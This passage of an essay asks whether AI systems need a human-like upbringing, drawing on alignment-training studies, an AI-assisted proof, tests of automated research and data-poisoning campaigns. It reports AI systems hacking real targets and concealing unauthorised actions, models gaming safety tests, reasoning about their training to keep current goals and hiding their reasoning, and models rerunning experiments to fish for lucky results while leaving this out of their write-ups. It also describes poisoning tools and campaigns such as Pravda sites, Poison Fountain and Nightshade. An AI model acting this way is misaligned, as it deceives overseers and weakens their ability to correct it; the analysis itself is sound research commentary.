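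Claude's behaviour outside tests is also a reason not to take a low rate of misconduct in tests as proof of good conduct in use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have used hacking techniques against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and published this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods aren't enough on their own to align a model.

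*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. AI agents devised training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used for development, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Still, researchers could already define and measure these problems, and training that makes a model less deceptive in many settings doesn't necessarily make it kinder or fairer.

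These experiments can give the impression that vice spreads more easily than virtue, partly because researchers judge the two by different standards. They consider it a striking spread of bad behaviour when a model trained on insecure code gives hostile answers to 5% of unrelated questions, but developers count it as a failure when a model trained on good advice still misbehaves in 5% of unrelated situations.

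### Models that think about their own training

All these methods assume that developers can reward or correct a model's behaviour during training. A model that understands how training works could interfere by choosing its behaviour based on how the resulting rewards would change it. This would give it some influence over what it became.

If a model worked out during training that its answers would shape later versions of itself, it might give the answers it expected to preserve its current goals. That might do little harm if its developers wanted those goals, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them. This is Muehlhauser's argument about capable agents protecting their goals, applied to training.

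Outsiders often can't tell what a model was rewarded for during training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by extending its predecessor GLM-5.2's fine-tuning recipe to a larger and more varied set of simulated tasks, but did not disclose the training data specific to the new model.

Models already reason about what a test rewards, which OpenAI calls metagaming, and they sometimes get it wrong. For example, a model may correctly recognize a safety test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but conclude that the test rewards obedience. By the end of one long reinforcement learning run, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that OpenAI's researchers had trouble telling whether the model thought it was in training.

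This makes scores for character harder to interpret, since they can be too high or too low. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a comparison in which models that often reasoned like this obeyed warnings more reliably in real use than in similar tests, though one might have expected them to behave better when they suspected a test. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

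Researchers know about such reasoning mainly because models write it down, and models may not always do so. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If later models plan around their training without writing it down, developers would have to look for signs of this planning in the models' internal activity.

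### What this does to the case for innate drives

Byrnes argues that good aims require innate social drives as well as suitable experience. Nobody built such drives into Claude or the Geodesic models, but stories and advice still changed what they did. The models must therefore have had some mechanism that responded to the stories and advice, which in Yudkowsky's terms is the machinery attached to the lever.

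That machinery most likely comes from human writing. Training on insecure code can make a model hostile only if the model already connects the two, and people who write about sabotage and spite often connect them. Similarly, in the classroom comparison, a request for a lesson can excuse bad code only if the model has learned something about teachers and motives. A model can therefore acquire from text much of what it needs to respond to moral teaching, which weakens the claim that a machine needs innate drives before teaching can improve its conduct.

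It doesn't help with a machine that lacks those concepts. Every model in these experiments had first been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and even the Geodesic filter removed only discussion of AI, leaving everything people had written about each other. Byrnes's imaginary chess program learns by playing against itself and is trained on no human writing. If future systems learn mostly by acting and much less from text, the success of stories with language models may not apply to them.

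The experiments also leave open whether the models have acquired motives or only learned to play a better character. Some evidence points to a character. Claude behaved better under its own name, and even after training on the constitution, the model gave Kutasov and colleagues different answers about what Claude believed and what it believed itself. Byrnes would call such good conduct imitation. The difference may not matter to a user as long as the model stays in character, but it would matter a great deal if an unfamiliar situation led the model to play a different character.

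Innate drives might also help keep a model's good conduct stable, though these studies didn't test that. Writing sloppy code for a few months seldom makes a programmer hate humanity, perhaps partly because of ordinary human attachments. The models changed after comparatively little training, both for the better and for the worse. To find out whether social drives would make them more stable, researchers would have to build some into a model and then train it on the insecure code.

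## What systems in use show

Some highly capable AI systems have never had anything like a childhood, so they didn't need one for the abilities they have. Deployed systems are less informative about poisoned data, because outsiders can rarely see what a commercial model was trained on.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The pattern depends on where the zeta function equals zero. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, and for more than 160 years nobody could prove it.

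On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since student days and chose the general approach. Claude then supplied much of the argument, including parts in areas Alpöge knew less well. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

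The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers stated the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several programs then checked the proof itself, including two that have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, and another of a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later.

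It was also the latest of several results. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the first to May, when an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

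Claude has no body and had no caregivers. Anthropic trained it on text and then with reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't publish the order of the data, but no developer is known to start a leading model on simple children's language and progress to advanced subjects. K2-Horizon's published recipe begins with web pages, code and scientific papers. High ability therefore doesn't always require a body, caregivers or a child's order of learning.

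Alpöge, who had a human childhood, steered this work, but an earlier attempt involved less steering. Anthropic reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude was asked to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians later studied and validated the result.

The refutation covers only abilities that such systems have shown. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still be bad at planning a wedding.

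### Other people's childhoods

The best reply is that Claude had human experience at second hand. Its method for the Riemann hypothesis descends from one the mathematician Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem, and Rubinstein has listed the published results that the proof uses. Anthropic likewise says that the August result drew on decades of earlier research. The people who wrote those papers had bodies and parents, and learned to count before they learned algebra. On this view, Claude could do the mathematics without such an upbringing only because people who had one had written about it first.

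This reply is sound, but the proof shows only that a machine can do without first-hand human experience. The machine may still have needed to learn from people's experience second-hand.

Some narrower systems have relied much less on the written record. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, point to AlphaZero, which played against itself and found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. Their other example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error in a formal proving system:

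100 million ÷ 100,000 = 1,000 proofs of its own for every human one

In chess and formal mathematics, a program can check each attempt itself, so it can go far beyond what people have written, although people still supplied the rules of chess and the language of the proofs. Few other subjects have such an easy and reliable check, so the reply that appeals to the written record remains strong there.

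The reply weakens the case for a human-like education, though. If a machine can get what it needs from childhood by reading what adults have written, its developers don't have to give it a childhood. A preschool would at most help the machine learn more efficiently, or learn things that nobody has written down.

### What the models still can't do

Research on AI itself is a good place to look for missing abilities, since models are trained on a great deal of writing about it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a recent method by human researchers. SDPO has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours on a graphics processor,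 equal to running one chip for 125 days.

Neither came close to the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and left out improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods it had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

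Both models' write-ups suggested otherwise. When they got stuck, the models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's didn't mention them. The same error exaggerated the benefit of teaching combinatorics before algebra, but here the models' own notes show that they knew what the reruns would do.

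Newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a method based on an unacknowledged partial copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Even these models fell short of the original, so they had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

The test is demanding because published methods are ones that worked, and most unsuccessful human projects are never published. It also covers only one method. But it shows that a model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still lack something a good research team has. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists creativity and judgement among current limitations, and adds that the need to gather data from real experiments could slow progress even if models acquired both.

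Some of these gaps are closing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run a finished model. OpenAI still describes people as central to the research.

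Children remain far ahead in two other respects. They learn a language from about 1/250,000 of the text used to train DeepSeek's larger model. They also keep learning, whereas a released model's parameters stay fixed.

The BabyLM results suggest that giving a language model a child's input doesn't make it learn as efficiently as a child. Besides their upbringing, children have brains that learn quickly from birth and never stop learning. A better learning method could be the missing ingredient, and engineers might find one without imitating any part of an upbringing.

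### Learning from consequences

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people can't take AI much beyond what people know, and that the next systems will learn mainly from their own experience. Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton, a pioneer of learning by reward, wrote the essay that named the "bitter lesson".

They expect an agent to have one long stream of experience that may last years, instead of short conversations. It would act through more than dialogue, for instance by operating a telescope or a laboratory robot. Its rewards would come from the consequences of its actions, and it would be free to find ways of reasoning that don't imitate human thought.

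The change in rewards is the most important. Today a person often judges a model's answer before anyone has tried it. A rater who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake would taste, so the model learns to produce recipes that look good to raters, and it can't discover a better one that raters underestimate. Silver and Sutton would instead base the reward on a report from someone who baked the cake. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results.

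Their strongest argument is about old ideas. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved past both by testing predictions against the world. A model trained only on text could not find the errors that all its sources share, just as no amount of data reveals the right label when most of the labels are wrong in the same way.

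If agents of this kind overtook models trained mostly on text, it would show that interaction matters for ability. That is one part of a human upbringing, but the interaction needn't resemble a child's. A program that adjusts its advice according to thousands of heart rates has no caregiver and no body of its own. (Silver and Sutton don't exclude human contact. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience.)

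The idea is more a research programme than a test, so it is hard to say what result would refute it. Progress since 2025 only partly fits it. Leading models now train heavily on rewards, some from programs that check the answer, but they still start with an enormous amount of human text. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the recent progress in mathematics is due to the rewards and how much to the text. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the two call synthetic data "a big mistake", although K2-Horizon's developers relied on it heavily.

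Silver and Sutton sketch how an AI system could learn values. A second network would decide which measurements count as reward, and users' satisfaction would correct it over time, so a little human feedback could steer a lot of independent learning. Such a system would learn what satisfies its users, but measurements such as heart rates and exam results can't show whether it would treat anyone else well.

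### A model from 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a sharper test in February 2026. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein published in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI."

The test is directly relevant to the written-record reply. A model that passed would have learned everything from other people's writing and still reached an idea that none of them had written down. That result would make it hard to argue that great science needs a scientist who has lived in the world.

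In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that a language model would fail to come up with general relativity on its own. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, and induction draws a general rule from many cases. Abduction proposes a new explanation, as when someone sees a flooded street on a dry day and thinks of a burst pipe. Zahavy concludes that general relativity took abduction, because Einstein had very few observations to generalize from and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. Einstein himself described a jump from sensory experience to axioms. Zahavy thinks a language model could do the deductions once it had Einstein's assumptions, but is "structurally incapable" of the jump. He thinks models that simulate the physical world might supply the missing grounding.

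Small versions of the test already exist, and Zhang Jiaxin (2026) describes several in *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report based on a feature in *Nature*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900. Hla then gave it descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It never developed this idea, and it mostly imitated the style of old physics without making progress.

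Nick Levine, an independent computer scientist, and colleagues set the limit at 1930, but old documents often carry the wrong date, and scanning introduces more mistakes. Their model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, so later knowledge must have leaked in. A full-scale version of Hassabis's test would have the same weakness, because a few misdated physics lectures could reveal the answer.

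So far, these failures are only weak evidence for Zahavy's view. Individuals and small teams built the models, which are presumably far weaker than Claude or GPT-6, and much less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on. A present-day model of the same size might do no better at inventing a theory. A failure would be stronger evidence if developers also trained a model of the same size on the same amount of text, but with no cut-off date, and it could do advanced physics.

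Another experiment counts against the idea that training a model on observations rather than books would be enough. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model the movements of planets in many imaginary solar systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about orbits, but instead of that one simple law it produced a different, incorrect law for each solar system.

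Mathematical results from 2026 suggest that "structurally incapable" is too strong. Mullainathan regards the Erdős result from May as a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some new, small-scale abstractions, though it also relied on ideas already in the literature. Developing general relativity would take a bigger step, and in physics the final check is observation rather than proof.

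### The Pravda network

People have tried to influence AI models through the open web, but public evidence that they have corrupted one is rare. Such evidence has to show both that their material entered the training data and that it changed the model's behavior.

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites are awkward to use and have few readers, the group suggested in early 2025 that they might really be meant for the software that collects training data, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The suggestion is reasonable, but the group inferred the motive from the sites' design, and the sites might also be meant to fill up search results.

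In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported a test of ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways, one of which imitated a user who wanted help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers, and seven of the ten cited the network's articles as sources.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates when they tested four chatbots. Only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. These references tended to appear where reputable coverage was scarce. Alyukov and colleagues call this scarcity a data void and think it explains the results better than grooming does. The two tests used different questions, so the difference between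 33% and 5% doesn't mean the chatbots had improved.

Neither figure shows that a model learned the claims in training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and a link to a Pravda article suggests that the chatbot has just retrieved it. A developer can quickly block a list of websites from being retrieved, but correcting a claim stored in the model's parameters takes further training.

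Asking again with search turned off is a better test. If the model still repeats the claim, it learned the claim in training. But the network may not be the source, because it mostly copies what Russian state media and Telegram channels have already published. To find out where the model learned it, a researcher would need the training data, or a false claim that had appeared only on the network's sites.

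The network's size is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose each article has 500 tokens and all of one year's output gets into a training set as large as DeepSeek's:

3.6 million × 500 = 1.8 billion tokens

1.8 billion ÷ 33 trillion ≈ 0.005%

That is thousands of times more text than Souly's 250 documents contained, but most of the network's claims, unlike a backdoor, compete with honest reporting on the same events. Removing duplicates would also shrink the total considerably, since the sites publish the same stories repeatedly. The danger is greatest for claims so obscure that nobody has denied them, and searches for those claims are also the most likely to return the network's pages.

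### Poison Fountain

*The Register* reported in January 2026 that a handful of people, some of whom said they worked at large American AI companies, were asking website owners to help damage AI models through a project called Poison Fountain. Owners add links that people would normally ignore but that data-collecting software follows, and the links lead to code with subtle errors. The organizers consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity, and were encouraged by Anthropic's finding that a small number of documents can be enough to damage a model.

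That finding was about backdoors, so it doesn't fit their method very well. Faulty code without a trigger is closer to ordinary noise in a large amount of working code, and public code already contained many bugs before anyone added them deliberately. Developers can also run code to see whether it works, both when they choose training data and when they reward a model for programs that pass tests, although subtle errors would get past some of these checks.

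*The Register*'s report gave no evidence that any model had trained on the material. Website owners can see in their logs that a company's software has fetched a page, but not whether the company kept it. A fixed source of poisoned data is also relatively easy to block once its address is public. The project may do more to make developers careful about their data than to damage their models.

### Pictures that mislead a model

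Artists object that companies train image generators on their work without permission. Researchers at the University of Chicago have released two free programs for them. One of them, Glaze, makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. It is mainly a defense against people copying a particular artist.

Nightshade, released in January 2024, is a tool for attacking image generators through their training data. It changes a picture of a dog so that a person still sees a dog but a model detects features of, say, a cat. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts drawing cats when a user asks for dogs. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2024) report in *Nightshade* that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt one subject in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, and that the damage spread to related words. So few are enough because even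 a very large training set contains relatively few pictures of any one subject.

The effect is real, but the team showed it by feeding altered pictures to models it had trained itself. People reportedly downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. The download count doesn't show how many altered pictures ended up online, how many a company collected, or whether enough of them showed the same subject to have an effect. Pictures altered after a company has collected its data also can't affect the model it trains on that data.

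Developers can also counter the changes artists make to their pictures. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, got around Glaze and similar tools with simple methods such as enlarging the picture with ordinary software. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a program that detected 99.98% of pictures altered by Nightshade and could remove most of the alteration. Artists have to choose their changes before publishing a picture, while developers can wait for a better program to remove them. Anthropic sees the same advantage for those defending against poisoned text.

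Companies rarely disclose whether they use such a program. Anyone can search the released part of K2-Horizon's training data for Pravda articles, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can search their own. A company that found poisoned data would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. If it reported finding none, outsiders couldn't check the claim, and the search might have missed a trigger nobody thought to look for.
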